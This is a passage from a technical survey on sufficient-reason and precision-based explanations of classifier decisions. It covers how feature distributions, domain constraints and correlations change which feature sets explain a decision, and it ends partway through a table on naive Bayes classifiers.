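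Under any product distribution, fixing a feature with a positive score never lowers precision, and fixing one with a negative score never raises it. Subercaseaux and colleagues use this to prove that if a set has precision of at least δ and removing any single feature drops it below δ, the set is subset-minimal. Such a set contains no features with negative scores, because removing one would not lower precision. If a smaller subset also had precision of at least δ, we could add back all but one of the missing features without lowering precision. The original set would then still reach δ with one feature removed, which contradicts the assumption. Repeated deletion therefore finds subset-minimal explanations of linear models for any marginals, provided we can check precision.

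The result on smallest explanations assumes the uniform distribution. Under this assumption, the k features with the highest scores form the most precise set of size k, so the algorithm only needs to find the smallest k that meets the precision threshold δ. Computing the precision exactly is intractable even for linear models, but sampling reliably shows whether it meets the threshold unless the true value is very close to it. The algorithm avoids most such cases by picking a random threshold within ε of δ. It then finds k by binary search and returns a set that is, with high probability, a smallest explanation for the threshold it picked.

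A user who can accept a precision slightly below δ gets a set no larger than the smallest one for δ. But the smallest explanations for two nearby thresholds can differ in size by a factor of almost √d, where d is the number of features, so a user who insists on δ may get a much larger explanation. The running time is polynomial but long. For 500 features, ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives more than 100 million sampled completions at each step of the search, and Subercaseaux and colleagues say this setting takes a lot of computation.

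When feature values have unequal frequencies, choosing the features with the highest scores can fail to find the smallest explanation. In one example, five features have weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, the threshold is 5 and the input is (1,0,0,1,1). The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Under the uniform distribution, fixing features 1 and 3 gives a precision of 0.875, while fixing features 1 and 4 gives only 0.625. Now suppose feature 3 equals 0, its observed value, in 95% of inputs. Fixing it then achieves little, because it almost always has that value anyway. The precision stays at 0.875 for features 1 and 3 but rises to 0.9625 for features 1 and 4. At δ = 0.9, selecting by score therefore gives three features, although features 1 and 4 are enough.

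Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists for general product distributions, and expect that finding one will need new techniques. Selection by score still works if every feature has the same probability of matching the input. They state this condition slightly incorrectly, as every feature having the same probability of equalling 1. If each feature equals 1 in 90% of cases, an observed 0 is rarer than an observed 1 and may be worth fixing first despite a lower score.

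Another of their examples shows how much a high precision can depend on the uniform distribution. A model has 1,000 features, all equal to 1 in the input. The first has a weight of 1,000, the rest have a weight of 1, and the threshold is 1,250. A strict explanation needs 251 features, but under the uniform distribution the first feature alone has a precision above 0.999999, because about 500 of the other 999 features will equal 1 and only 250 have to. If each of the others equals 1 in only 20% of cases, about 200 will equal 1 on average, and the precision of the first feature falls below 0.0001. Reaching a precision of 0.95 then takes roughly 90 features.

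### Frequencies centred on the input

In the input-centred distribution of Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), each feature independently keeps its observed value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), where the user chooses σ. This probability is 0.5 at σ = 0, 0.73 at σ = 1 and 0.85 at σ = 1.75. Every feature has the same chance of matching the input, so selecting features by score works for a linear model at any σ.

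Their explanations are small linear functions, with at most k non-zero weights, that reproduce the model's output on x exactly. They want to minimise the average distance between the model's output and f(x) over inputs for which the linear function gives the same output as it does for x. This error generalises one minus precision. They proved, using the uniform distribution, that finding the best explanation is NP^PP-hard for neural networks.

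Instead, they minimise the average squared gap between the linear function and the model over all sampled inputs, which is much easier to estimate. The error they care about is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times this gap. This factor is one over the probability that k independent features all match x. For k = 5, it is 32 at σ = 0 and 4.8 at σ = 1. The same argument works with real frequencies, but the factor rises to 100,000 if each of the five observed values has a frequency of 0.1.

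The team tested the method on neural networks trained on 16 datasets, with k = 5 and σ = 1. LIME had a larger error on 15 datasets and tied on the other. On credit approvals, for example, the error was 0.043 for LIME and 0.007 for the exact version of the new method. When the team raised σ from 0 to 1.75, the error fell by a factor of about three on a census dataset and 1.7 on two regression datasets, but it did not fall steadily on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset. At a higher σ, the method tests the explanation on inputs more similar to x, so a lower error does not mean that the explanation is more informative about the model's other decisions.

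The way Koriche and colleagues encode numbers also limits what independent features can represent. They split a numerical attribute such as age into four ranges, with one yes-or-no feature for each, and let these features vary independently. At σ = 1, only about 40% of sampled inputs place a given attribute in exactly one range. The rest place it in several ranges or in none, which is impossible for a real person. Koriche and colleagues list relaxing the independence assumption as future work.

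### Whose frequencies to use

Wang and colleagues assume an accurate model of the feature distribution, but a model can only be accurate about a particular population, and the definition of a δ-sufficient set does not specify which one. Yet people naturally read precision as a share of some population. Subercaseaux and colleagues introduce the idea with a bank customer whose explanation holds for 95% of applicants with her profile. Their algorithm for near-smallest explanations does not compute that figure, because it uses the uniform distribution, under which 95% is a share of possible profiles rather than of applicants.

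The training data are the easiest source of marginals, but they may describe past customers or a sample balanced to contain equal numbers of approvals and refusals. Frequencies among current applicants are better for telling an applicant how often the explanation holds. In the loan example, if home ownership falls from 50% to 20% because the bank attracts younger applicants, the precision of employment alone drops from 0.9 to 0.84, so at δ = 0.9 the explanation needs both features again.

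Small errors in the marginals can also make a precision guarantee false. In the example with 20 checks, fixing 15 gives a precision of 0.951 if the pass rate is 0.99. If the true rate is 0.98, the precision is 0.904, below the claimed 0.95.

An applicant may care more about people in a similar position than about all applicants. Suppose that among seasonal workers, 80% are employed when they apply, half own homes, and only 30% have a payslip. Employment alone then has a precision of 0.65 and the payslip alone has a precision of 0.9, so at δ = 0.9 only the payslip is sufficient by itself. For applicants in general, either feature is sufficient by itself. Both results are correct for the same decision, so any precision given in an explanation should come with the population it refers to.

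The narrowest possible group is the applicants who share the fixed values. Its frequencies change with S. To test employment, we would use the rate of home ownership among the employed, and to test the payslip, the rate among people with payslips. These frequencies no longer form a single product distribution, and they bring back some of the correlation between features that such a distribution leaves out.

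## Explanations that must never fail: only possible inputs matter

At δ = 1 an explanation must hold without exception, so the frequencies of feature values no longer matter. In the previous section's model with 20 checks, the empty set is enough at δ = 0.95 if nearly everyone passes every check. At δ = 1 the explanation must list all 20 checks, whatever the pass rate, as long as applicants sometimes fail each one. If it omits a check, an applicant can match the explanation and still fail that check.

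The general proof is short. For any distribution D over finitely many inputs,

1 − precision of S = (total probability of the completions of S that get a different decision from x) / Pr(z_S = x_S).

The numerator is a sum of nonnegative probabilities, so it is zero only if every completion with a different decision has probability zero. S therefore has precision 1 exactly when no such completion is in the support of D. Two distributions with the same support have the same sufficient sets at δ = 1. If the support contains every input, these sets are the sufficient reasons of the strict definition.

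The proof needs a finite domain. If a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, a continuous distribution gives each value probability zero, so a set can have precision 1 even though one completion gets a different decision.

Shrinking the support can remove completions that disagree with the prediction but never add them, so every sufficient set stays sufficient and smaller sets may become sufficient too. Suppose only employed people can have a payslip, so the loan applications (0,1,0) and (0,1,1) are impossible. The payslip alone is now sufficient to explain the approval of (1,1,0), because its only possible completions are (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), which are both approved. Employment alone is still insufficient, because (1,0,0) is possible and the classifier rejects it.

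A strong tendency does not have this effect. If one applicant in a million has a payslip but no job and no home, a strict explanation must include both features again.

### What a strict explanation takes for granted

The proof above shows that strict explanations don't require features to be independent or uniformly distributed. They stay the same if we replace the uniform distribution with the real frequencies of jobs, payslips and homes, or with a joint distribution in which 99.9% of employed people have payslips, as long as every combination keeps a nonzero probability. Yet Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, write that formal methods assume features to be "independent and uniformly distributed", and similar statements are common.

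Explanations that must never fail require every combination of feature values to be possible. Independence guarantees this if each value occurs at all, since a product of positive frequencies is positive. Independence is not necessary, though, because strongly correlated features can still appear in every combination. Later in their paper, Yu and colleagues describe the assumption as every combination being possible, but they treat that as equivalent to independence and uniformity. For the original claim they cite Wäldchen and colleagues, who needed the uniform distribution to define precision for thresholds below 1.

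A strict explanation is flawed if it includes a feature only to exclude impossible applicants, such as people with a payslip but no job, but it is not flawed just because real applicants are not uniformly distributed.

The standard definition still covers every combination of feature values. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines an explanation over the whole feature space, without mentioning a distribution, and cites domain constraints and learned rules as extensions. Its running example is the loan rule, and it uses a table of the eight inputs to find the only strict explanation for refusing (1,0,0), which is x2 = 0 and x3 = 0.

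### Leaving the classifier undefined on impossible inputs

*Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) starts from a medical example. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "the patient takes A and does not take B" is longer than necessary, because taking A already rules out taking B.

Gorji and Rubin want two classifiers that agree on every possible input to have the same explanations, even if they disagree on impossible inputs. They therefore treat the classifier as a partial function that keeps its output on possible inputs and has no output on impossible ones. A set of features is sufficient if each of its completions either gets the same decision as x or is impossible.

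Their smallest example is a classifier with two features that outputs 1 when X1 equals X2 and 0 otherwise. Without constraints, the only sufficient reason for its decision on either (1,1) or (0,0) consists of both features. The constraint X1 → X2 rules out (1,0). For instance, X1 could mean that a patient is pregnant and X2 that the patient is a woman. Under this constraint, fixing X1 = 1 leaves (1,1) as the only possible input, so X1 = 1 alone explains that decision. Similarly, X2 = 0 alone explains the decision on (0,0). Fixing X2 = 1 does not explain the decision on (1,1), because (0,1) is still possible and gets the output 0.

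The reduction can be much larger. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when all n features equal 1. Without constraints on the inputs, the reason for that output must list all n features. If X1 = 1 forces all the others to equal 1, then X1 = 1 is a sufficient reason by itself.

Gorji and Rubin prove that constraints never lengthen the shortest reason. A set of features that fixes the decision on all its completions also fixes it on the completions that the constraints allow. We can then delete any features the constraints make unnecessary until the set is subset-minimal, so every reason without constraints contains a reason under the constraints.

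In a longer example, a company uses a classifier to choose which computer science graduates to interview. The features record whether a student took Logic, Knowledge Representation, Probability and Artificial Intelligence. One student took only the last two and gets an interview. Without constraints, the only sufficient reason for this decision is that the student took Probability and Artificial Intelligence but not Logic. But the university requires Probability before Artificial Intelligence, so the reason no longer needs to include Probability.

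Under the constraints, taking Knowledge Representation is a sufficient reason by itself for selecting a student. The university admits students to that course only if they have taken Logic or Artificial Intelligence, and the classifier selects everyone who took it with either one. Without the constraints, the explanation for a student who took Logic and Knowledge Representation but neither of the other courses must include both courses the student took.

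### Implication or conjunction

To use existing software, we have to assign an output to every impossible input. Let φ be a formula that is true when the classifier outputs 1, and κ a formula that is true when an input is possible. Two natural ways to combine them are κ → φ, which is true on every impossible input, and κ ∧ φ, which is false on every impossible input.

The choice makes a large difference. In the loan example, κ is the constraint that anyone with a payslip is employed. The table gives the subset-minimal reasons for approving (1,1,1), an employed homeowner with a payslip.

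| Formula | Output on impossible inputs | Reasons for approving (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| κ → φ | approval | {x2} and {x3} |
| φ | whatever the classifier returns | {x3} and {x1, x2} |
| κ ∧ φ | refusal | {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} |

Under κ ∧ φ, owning a home no longer explains the approval by itself. The formula is false for a home owner with a payslip and no job, so the explanation must also include employment to exclude this case, even though it is impossible.

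A set is sufficient when all its completions are approved, so approving more inputs can shorten the reasons but never lengthen them. The implication κ → φ approves every impossible input and the conjunction approves none, so any other way of classifying the impossible inputs falls between the two. Gorji and Rubin (2021) rank the implication as giving the most concise reasons and the conjunction the least in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, an earlier version of the paper. They also prove that the reasons for κ → φ are exactly those of the partial function, so any program that finds unconstrained reasons can find constrained ones by running on κ → φ.

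For a refusal, the right formula is κ → not φ. The impossible inputs always get the decision we are explaining.

Gorji and Rubin tested the method on a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injury, trained on data from 6,945 patients. The tree uses categories such as age group, with one yes-or-no feature for each category, and the constraint requires exactly one feature per group to equal 1. For one patient, the path through the tree has five conditions. The reason computed without the constraint has four, two of which exclude the two highest age groups. With the constraint, three conditions are enough, because stating the patient's age group excludes all the others. With κ ∧ φ, the reason must fix all 25 features that encode categories.

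Most of this tree's 109,120 inputs had a reason, constrained or unconstrained, with at most two conditions. Gorji and Rubin compared reason lengths on the 5,440 that did not. Among these, the share whose shortest reason had five conditions fell from 44% for unconstrained reasons to 7% for constrained ones.

### Learning the rules from data

Gorji and Rubin took their constraints from data encodings, course requirements and the rules of a game. Nobody has written down such constraints for most datasets, so Yu and colleagues extracted rules automatically. Their program ignores the class column and treats each feature in turn as the target. It then searches for the shortest if-then rules for that feature with no exceptions in the training data. Each rule also covers its contrapositives, so the program blocks these to avoid duplicates.

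On a simplified version of Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000, the program finds the rule

if Relationship = Husband, then Status = Married.

One man in the data is a married high-school graduate who works in sales. Without rules, the explanation for his predicted high income consists of education, marital status, occupation and relationship. With the rule, the explanation no longer needs marital status, because being a husband already implies that he is married.

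In the explanation method, the solver must now look for a completion that obeys every rule and leads to a different decision.

In 2022 Yu and colleagues tested this on 24 public datasets, in 62 versions that divided numerical features into different numbers of intervals. They used rules with at most five conditions and conclusions combined, averaging about 2,000 rules per dataset. The table shows how the average size of the smallest explanations changed on four of the datasets.

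| Dataset | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| COMPAS | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

The largest reductions for single inputs were from 17 features to 2 for neural networks and from 14 to 2 for decision lists.

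Yu and colleagues conclude that rules also make explanations faster to compute, but their averages only partly support this. The average time per explanation fell from 2 to 1 milliseconds for decision lists and from 196 to 152 for neural networks, but rose slightly for boosted trees, from 80 to 82. When the team used rules from Eclat, an older rule-mining algorithm that produced more rules, explanations for boosted trees took longer to compute.

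The same rules increase the number of features that would have to change to alter the decision. Without constraints, losing the job is enough to turn the approval of (1,1,0) into a refusal. If only employed people have payslips, losing the job alone produces an impossible applicant, so that change no longer counts. For boosted trees on Adult, the smallest set of features that would have to change grew from an average of 1.10 features to 2.13.

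Yu and colleagues also used the rules to reassess LIME, SHAP and Anchors, checking how often the features each method named were enough to fix the decision. For LIME and SHAP, they counted only features whose scores favoured the decision. The table shows the percentage of correct explanations without and with the rules.

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
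| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

Both tests used the same explanations, but the second excluded the many counterexamples that broke a rule. Part of these methods' poor record in earlier strict tests may therefore be due to inputs that never occur.

However, these percentages don't rank the methods, because an explanation that names more features is more likely to pass, and most of the correct ones contained many unnecessary features. Anchors is also designed only for high precision, so a strict test holds it to a higher standard than it was designed to meet.

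### Too many correct explanations

Constraints never lengthen the shortest reason, but they can increase the number of reasons. Gorji and Rubin trained a tree to recognise wins for X on finished tic-tac-toe boards, and explained its decision on a board with three Xs in the top row. The decision had 8 sufficient reasons without constraints, 11 once they ruled out squares with both an X and an O, and 46 when they also required that X starts and the players take turns. One of the 46 consists of three blank squares and an O in the bottom right corner, and includes no X. It is correct because in a finished game with that pattern, O cannot have won and the blank squares rule out a draw.

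Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, argue that explanation methods need to both remove impossible inputs and account for the dependencies that constraints create between explanations. Ignoring these dependencies gives users redundant explanations.

In one of their examples, the classifier uses only f1 and outputs 1 when f1 = 0. The input with f1 = 1 and f2 = 0 is impossible. For the input (0,0), f1 = 0 is a sufficient reason, but so is f2 = 0, because f1 must be 0 whenever f2 is, even though the classifier never uses f2.

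The number of such reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a classifier returns the last of n features, and a constraint makes that feature equal 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the other features equal 1. If all features equal 1, the last feature explains the decision by itself, but so does every group of ⌊n/2⌋ other features. With 21 features, there are 184,756 such groups. If every combination of feature values were possible, the last feature would be the only explanation.

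Cooper and Amgoud's remedy uses coverage, the set of possible inputs that match an explanation. They discard an explanation if another explanation of the same decision covers all the same inputs and at least one more. In the first example, f1 = 0 covers (0,0) and (0,1), while f2 = 0 covers only (0,0), so f2 = 0 is discarded. In the second, the last feature covers every input that any of the 184,756 groups covers, so it is the only explanation left.

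The remedy also works for the refusal of the loan application (0,0,0), which has two subset-minimal reasons: no job and no home, or no payslip and no home. If only employed people have payslips, everyone without a job also has no payslip. The second reason then covers every applicant the first covers, plus employed applicants with neither a payslip nor a home, so we can discard the first.

Wide coverage can conflict with brevity. For the head-injury patient, a reason with three conditions names the patient's age group, while one with four conditions excludes only the two highest age groups. The longer reason applies to more patients, so Cooper and Amgoud's rule would keep it and discard the shorter one. Gorji and Rubin report both because they see no basis for choosing without knowing what the user prefers. Reporting both seems better for a single patient who wants a short answer, but coverage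 matters more to someone who will reuse the explanation for other patients.

Coverage also cannot always identify the feature that the classifier uses. If f1 and f2 are equal on every possible input, f1 = 0 and f2 = 0 cover the same inputs. Cooper and Amgoud's method then keeps one of them, which may be the one that the classifier ignores. No method that uses only possible inputs can avoid this, because replacing f1 with f2 in the classifier does not change its output on any of those inputs.

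Testing whether an explanation also has the widest coverage is complete for a complexity class that probably lies above the class for testing strict sufficiency.

### When a learned rule turns out to be false

Some constraints are true by definition, so using them carries no risk. For example, a person over 60 is also over 25, and nobody has two values for the same categorical feature. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) points out that conditions in decision trees are usually linked in such ways when the trees use numerical or categorical features. The software library PyXAI can take these links into account automatically when it computes explanations, according to its documentation page *Theories*.

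A rule learned from data may hold for every training row and still fail for the next applicant. An explanation that relies on the rule can then fail too, because the guarantee covers only inputs that obey the rules. Constraints from a trained detector of unrealistic inputs can also be wrong, with the same result.

Cooper and Amgoud describe an extreme case in which only the rows of a dataset count as possible inputs. Producing milk might then explain why a mouse is a mammal, and laying eggs might explain why an eagle is not. Both explanations hold for every row if the dataset has no platypus. But a platypus produces milk and lays eggs, so together the explanations would imply that it both is and is not a mammal.

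Yu and colleagues checked their rules on held-out data and found that they were about 99% accurate on average. Because there are many rules, this does not show that most new inputs satisfy all of them. If 2,000 rules each fail on 0.9% of new inputs, a new input breaks 18 of them on average, although the failures may be concentrated in a few unusual inputs.

Their better defence is that a single explanation usually depends on only some of the rules, and a user can inspect those. Their program first checks whether the explanation is sufficient without any rules. If not, it tries removing each rule in turn and keeps a rule only if the explanation would fail without it. The man in the Adult example would then see that education, occupation and relationship explain his prediction, provided that every husband is married.

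This helps when the user knows enough to judge the rule. One of the paper's examples is the rule that every man whose relationship is "not in family" is separated. It holds in a sample of six people, where only one man fits the description, but most readers can think of a man who lives alone and has never married. A rule that links five medical measurements would be much harder to judge. When Yu and colleagues removed the limit on rule length, more than a quarter of the useful rules for the recidivism data had more than five parts.

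Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, mined rules without exceptions from 13 datasets and added them to the constraints that hold by definition. Because arbitrary rules can make the search intractable even for a single tree, the team used a faster form of inference that may miss some consequences of the rules. Explanations of decision trees and random forests still became much shorter on some datasets, by more than 96% in the best case. As in earlier work, users can remove any rule they do not trust before the program computes an explanation.

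An invented loan example from the same paper shows why that option matters. A small random forest approves a 33-year-old with a permanent job and an income of $52,000. The explanation is that the applicant is between 26 and 60 and earns more than $50,000. Audemard and colleagues then suppose that the data contain no exception to the rule that everyone aged 26 to 60 earns more than $50,000, and that the user accepts this rule. Age alone is then enough to explain the approval. But a 40-year-old with a permanent job and an income of $20,000 also fits that explanation, and the forest refuses the loan. An applicant who saw only the shorter explanation could not notice the mistake, but one who also saw the rule could easily recognise it as false.

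## Correlated features: how independence misjudges an explanation

If 98% of employed people have a payslip, neither a domain constraint nor a product distribution can represent the link between the two features. To account for it, we have to draw each completion from the joint distribution of the features, conditional on the values we have fixed.

These draws are conditional completions. With the features in S held at their values in x, a completion z has the probability

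Pr(z | z_S = x_S) = Pr(z) / Pr(z_S = x_S).

Unlike under a product distribution, fixing one feature can now shift the frequencies of the others.

The decision to explain is again the loan classifier's approval of (1,1,0). The classifier approves an application if (x1 and x2) or x3. As before, 80% of applicants are employed, 80% have a payslip and 50% own a home. Home ownership is independent of the other two features, but nearly all applicants have either both a job and a payslip or neither.

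| | Payslip | No payslip |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 0.784 | 0.016 |
| Not employed | 0.016 | 0.184 |

If the features were independent, the four probabilities would be 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The marginals, meaning the frequencies of each single feature, are the same in both cases. But in the correlated population, fixing x1 = 1 raises the share of applicants with a payslip from 80% to 98%.

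| Fixed features | Precision if independent | Precision with conditional completions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.82 | 0.892 |
| x1 (employed) | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| x2 (payslip) | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| x3 (no home) | 0.64 | 0.784 |
| x1, x3 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 |

At δ = 0.95, a sufficient explanation must include both employment and the payslip if the features are assumed independent, but employment alone is enough for the real population. This is because the one refused completion of {x1}, (1,0,0), makes up 10% of the completions under independence but only 1% in the data.

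The correlation between employment and payslips is 0.9 here, but with these frequencies, a correlation of 0.5 is enough for employment alone to reach a precision of 0.95.

The gap can be much wider when a decision depends on many features. In the model with 20 checks, each with a pass rate of 0.99, an explanation must list 15 checks to reach δ = 0.95 if the checks are assumed independent. If applicants instead pass or fail all the checks together, the empty set already has a precision of 0.99.

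Drawing the free features together from a random applicant preserves the correlations among them but still ignores their correlations with the fixed features. For {x1}, we would copy the payslip and home status of a random applicant, employed or not, and get 0.9 again.

### Independence can also be too generous

So far, assuming independence has only made explanations longer than necessary. It can also make them too short, as a second classifier shows. Let f = x1 or x2, where each feature equals 1 in 90% of inputs, and suppose we want to explain the decision on (1,1).

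If the features are independent, both equal 0 in 1% of inputs, so the empty set has a precision of 0.99 and meets the threshold δ = 0.95. If one feature is a copy of the other, both equal 0 in 10% of inputs. The empty set then has a precision of 0.9, which is below the threshold, so assuming independence would lead us to accept an explanation that is not sufficient.

The features need not be exact copies. If their correlation is r, the precision of the empty set is 0.99 − 0.09r, which falls below 0.95 once r exceeds about 0.44.

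A short calculation explains why the error changes direction. Suppose two features equal 1 with probabilities p1 and p2, and let c be their covariance, which is positive if they tend to equal 1 together. Then

Pr(both equal 1) = p1p2 + c

Pr(at least one equals 1) = p1 + p2 − p1p2 − c.

Positive correlation makes it more likely that two conditions both hold and less likely that at least one does. Assuming independence sets c to zero, so it underestimates the probability of a decision that requires both conditions and overestimates the probability of a decision that requires only one of them.

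The loan classifier contains both kinds, so assuming independence can misjudge its explanations in either direction. Now suppose that employment is independent of the other features, but every home owner has a payslip. The frequencies are still 80%, 80% and 50%. An employed applicant is approved with a payslip or a home, which in this population means whenever they have a payslip. The precision of employment alone is therefore 0.8, compared with 0.9 under independence and 0.99 in the first population.

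Someone who knows only the marginals and wants to be cautious has to consider the worst joint distribution that fits them. For employment alone, the worst case is that all the applicants without a payslip are employed and own no home. These applicants are 20% of the total and would then be a quarter of the employed, so the precision would be 0.75. A set that passes at its worst-case precision passes for every population with the same marginals, which passing under independence does not guarantee.

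### The same-decision probability

Precision under conditional completions grew out of research on Bayesian networks, which describe a joint distribution using a graph of variables and a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents. In *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014) trace the idea to a 2010 paper by Darwiche and Choi. The idea was originally meant to help people who must decide on incomplete evidence, such as doctors choosing whether to order another test.

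Suppose the evidence e makes a hypothesis d probable enough to act on, because Pr(d | e) is at least a threshold T. The same-decision probability is the chance that we would still act on d after observing the remaining variables H:

SDP = the sum of Pr(h | e) over all values h of H for which Pr(d | e, h) ≥ T.

In one example, two sensors both give a positive reading, which raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.88, above the threshold of 0.6. Each sensor may be truthful, stuck on positive, or lying, so there are nine combinations. The probability of the hypothesis stays above the threshold in four of them. Those four have a total probability of 0.975, so inspecting the sensors is unlikely to change the decision.

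A second example shows how the same-decision probability differs from confidence in the hypothesis. Four sensors of different quality monitor for an intruder, and we raise the alarm if the probability of an intrusion exceeds 0.55. If the two weaker sensors are positive, the probability is 0.60 and we raise the alarm. After reading the other two sensors, we would keep that decision only if the best sensor is also positive, so the same-decision probability is 53%. If the two better sensors are positive instead, the probability of an intrusion is 0.74, and no readings from the weaker two can bring it below the threshold, so the same-decision probability is 100%.

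A decision can be less stable even when the belief is further above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and different sensor tables, Chen and colleagues obtain a same-decision probability of 0.781 for a belief of 0.775, and of 1 for a belief of 0.599. Stability depends on how much the unobserved sensors could still change the belief.

Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision Probability*, showed how the measure could help explain the decisions of Bayesian network classifiers. Wang and colleagues then separated the classifier from the distribution, so that any classifier, not only a Bayesian network, can make the decision. The distribution only describes how the classifier's input features occur together.

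Their version also refers to a different decision. In the original setting, the remaining variables are unknown, and we ask whether the decision made on partial evidence would stay the same if we knew them. To explain a decision, we instead start from a full input x, whose decision we already know, and hide some of its features. In the first loan population, someone told only that an applicant is employed would expect an approval and be right 99% of the time. For the applicant (1,0,0), who is employed but refused, employment therefore has a precision of only 0.01 as an explanation of the refusal.

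### Averaging the score instead of counting decisions

Many classifiers compute a score f(z) between 0 and 1 and approve an input if the score is at least a threshold T. Precision treats a completion with a score just above T the same as one with a score of 0.99. Wang and colleagues object that this difference matters in many fields, since a doctor cares more about the probability of cancer than about a yes-or-no prediction. Computing precision exactly is also intractable in general, even for simple joint distributions.

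They therefore select features by expected prediction, which is the average score over conditional completions:

EP(S) = the sum of f(z) × Pr(z | z_S = x_S) over all completions z of S.

Precision and expected prediction can rank explanations differently. Let T = 0.5, and suppose 90% of one set's completions score 0.6 and the rest score 0.4. Its precision is 0.9 and its expected prediction is 0.58. If 70% of another set's completions score 0.95 and the rest score 0.3, its precision is 0.7 and its expected prediction is 0.755. Maximising expected prediction selects the second set, although more of its completions score below T.

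A high expected prediction does guarantee a minimum precision. For an approval, let p be the precision of S and let U be an upper bound on the score of any completion. The completions that keep the decision make up a share p and score at most U. The others score less than T. The average is therefore at most pU + (1 − p)T, and solving for p gives

precision of S ≥ (EP(S) − T) / (U − T).

Wang and colleagues state this with a strict inequality, which fails if every completion scores exactly U.

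With T = 0.5 and U = 1, an expected prediction of 0.975 guarantees a precision of at least 0.95, while one of 0.6 guarantees only 0.2. Precision can really be that low. If slightly more than a fifth of the completions score 1 and the rest score just under 0.5, the average is about 0.6 even though the decision changes nearly four times out of five. The guarantee is also too weak to identify many good explanations. If every completion scores 0.51, precision is 1, but the formula guarantees only 0.02.

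The same argument works for log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)), which suit decision forests because each tree adds its own contribution to the total.

Wang and colleagues limit an explanation to k features and look for the set with the highest expected prediction. Among sets that tie, they prefer the one whose fixed values are most common in the data. This preference also removes superfluous features, because an input is at least as likely to match a subset of the fixed values as all of them. Their search builds sets one feature at a time and keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each size, so it may miss the best set.

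### Testing on handwritten digits and census data

Wang and colleagues needed a joint distribution that they could learn from data and condition quickly. They chose probabilistic circuits, which are networks of sums and products that represent a distribution and give the exact probability of any partial input. For each dataset they trained one circuit on the features and, separately, a forest of six decision trees as the classifier.

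Their first test used black-and-white images of handwritten 3s and 5s. They compared their explanations with those of Anchors, which searches for a small set of features with high precision on perturbed copies of the input. They set its precision target to 0.95. They explained 50 test images with each method, drew 10,000 completions of each explanation from the circuit, and measured how often the decision stayed the same.

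| Explanation | Average precision under the circuit |
|---|---|
| Anchors, target 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Wang and colleagues, same number of pixels as Anchors | 0.86 |
| Wang and colleagues, up to 10 pixels | 0.99 |
| Wang and colleagues, up to 20 pixels | 1.00 |

Anchors estimated its precision on a different distribution, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.66 is not evidence of a calculation error. The gap shows that a set of pixels can look nearly sufficient on perturbed images and still fail on a third of the images that are plausible under the circuit. This is another example of the generous error, here with a real classifier.

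The larger explanations also made visual sense. They consisted mostly of pixels in the upper half, where a 3 differs from a 5, and included black pixels in places where the other digit would have a stroke. For some misclassified images, a reader could guess the model's incorrect label from the explanation alone.

The second test used the Adult census data. Wang and colleagues removed three features so they could find the smallest strict explanations by trying every subset of the remaining 11.

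| Explanation | Average number of features | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest strict explanation | 4.30 | 1 |
| Anchors | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| Wang and colleagues, same size limit as Anchors | 2.17 | 0.97 |
| Wang and colleagues, one feature | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues, two features | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues, three features | 2.99 | 0.98 |

Giving up certainty shortened the explanations from 4.3 features to two. The shorter explanations had an average precision of 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so some people received one that held less often than that. Anchors, which did poorly on the digits, did at least as well as the new method on this dataset, with slightly fewer features and slightly higher precision.

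The scoring favours the method of Wang and colleagues because their search chooses features using the same circuit that supplies the test completions, while Anchors does not use that circuit. If the circuit has learned a correlation that does not exist, the search can choose features based on it, and those features will still score well. Testing on real rows held out from training would be fairer. This would be feasible on the census data, since many people share any two common values.

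The experiments also don't isolate the effect of correlation. That would require running the same search twice, once with the circuit and once with a product distribution that has the same frequencies, and comparing the explanations. Wang and colleagues compared their method only with Anchors and strict explanations, so part of the difference may come from the search itself.

### A classifier that contains its own correlations

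A naive Bayes classifier is an unusual case because its parameters already define a joint distribution. For each class, it stores how common the class is and how often each feature takes each value within it. It treats features as independent within a class, so

Pr(c, z) = Pr(c) × Pr(z1 | c) × Pr(z2 | c) × ...

and it predicts the class c with the highest value. The word "naive" refers to this independence, which makes it easy to assume that the features are independent in general. They are not. All of them depend on the class, so one feature carries information about the class and, through it, about the other features. The four intrusion sensors form a model of this type.

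*On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2022) measures precision under the assumption that features are independent and uniformly distributed. Its running example has five true-or-false features, and 10% of cases are positive. The classifier predicts the positive class for the example's input.

| Feature | Observed value | Frequency of that value in the positive class | In the negative class |
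|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 2 | false | 0.95 | 0.05 |
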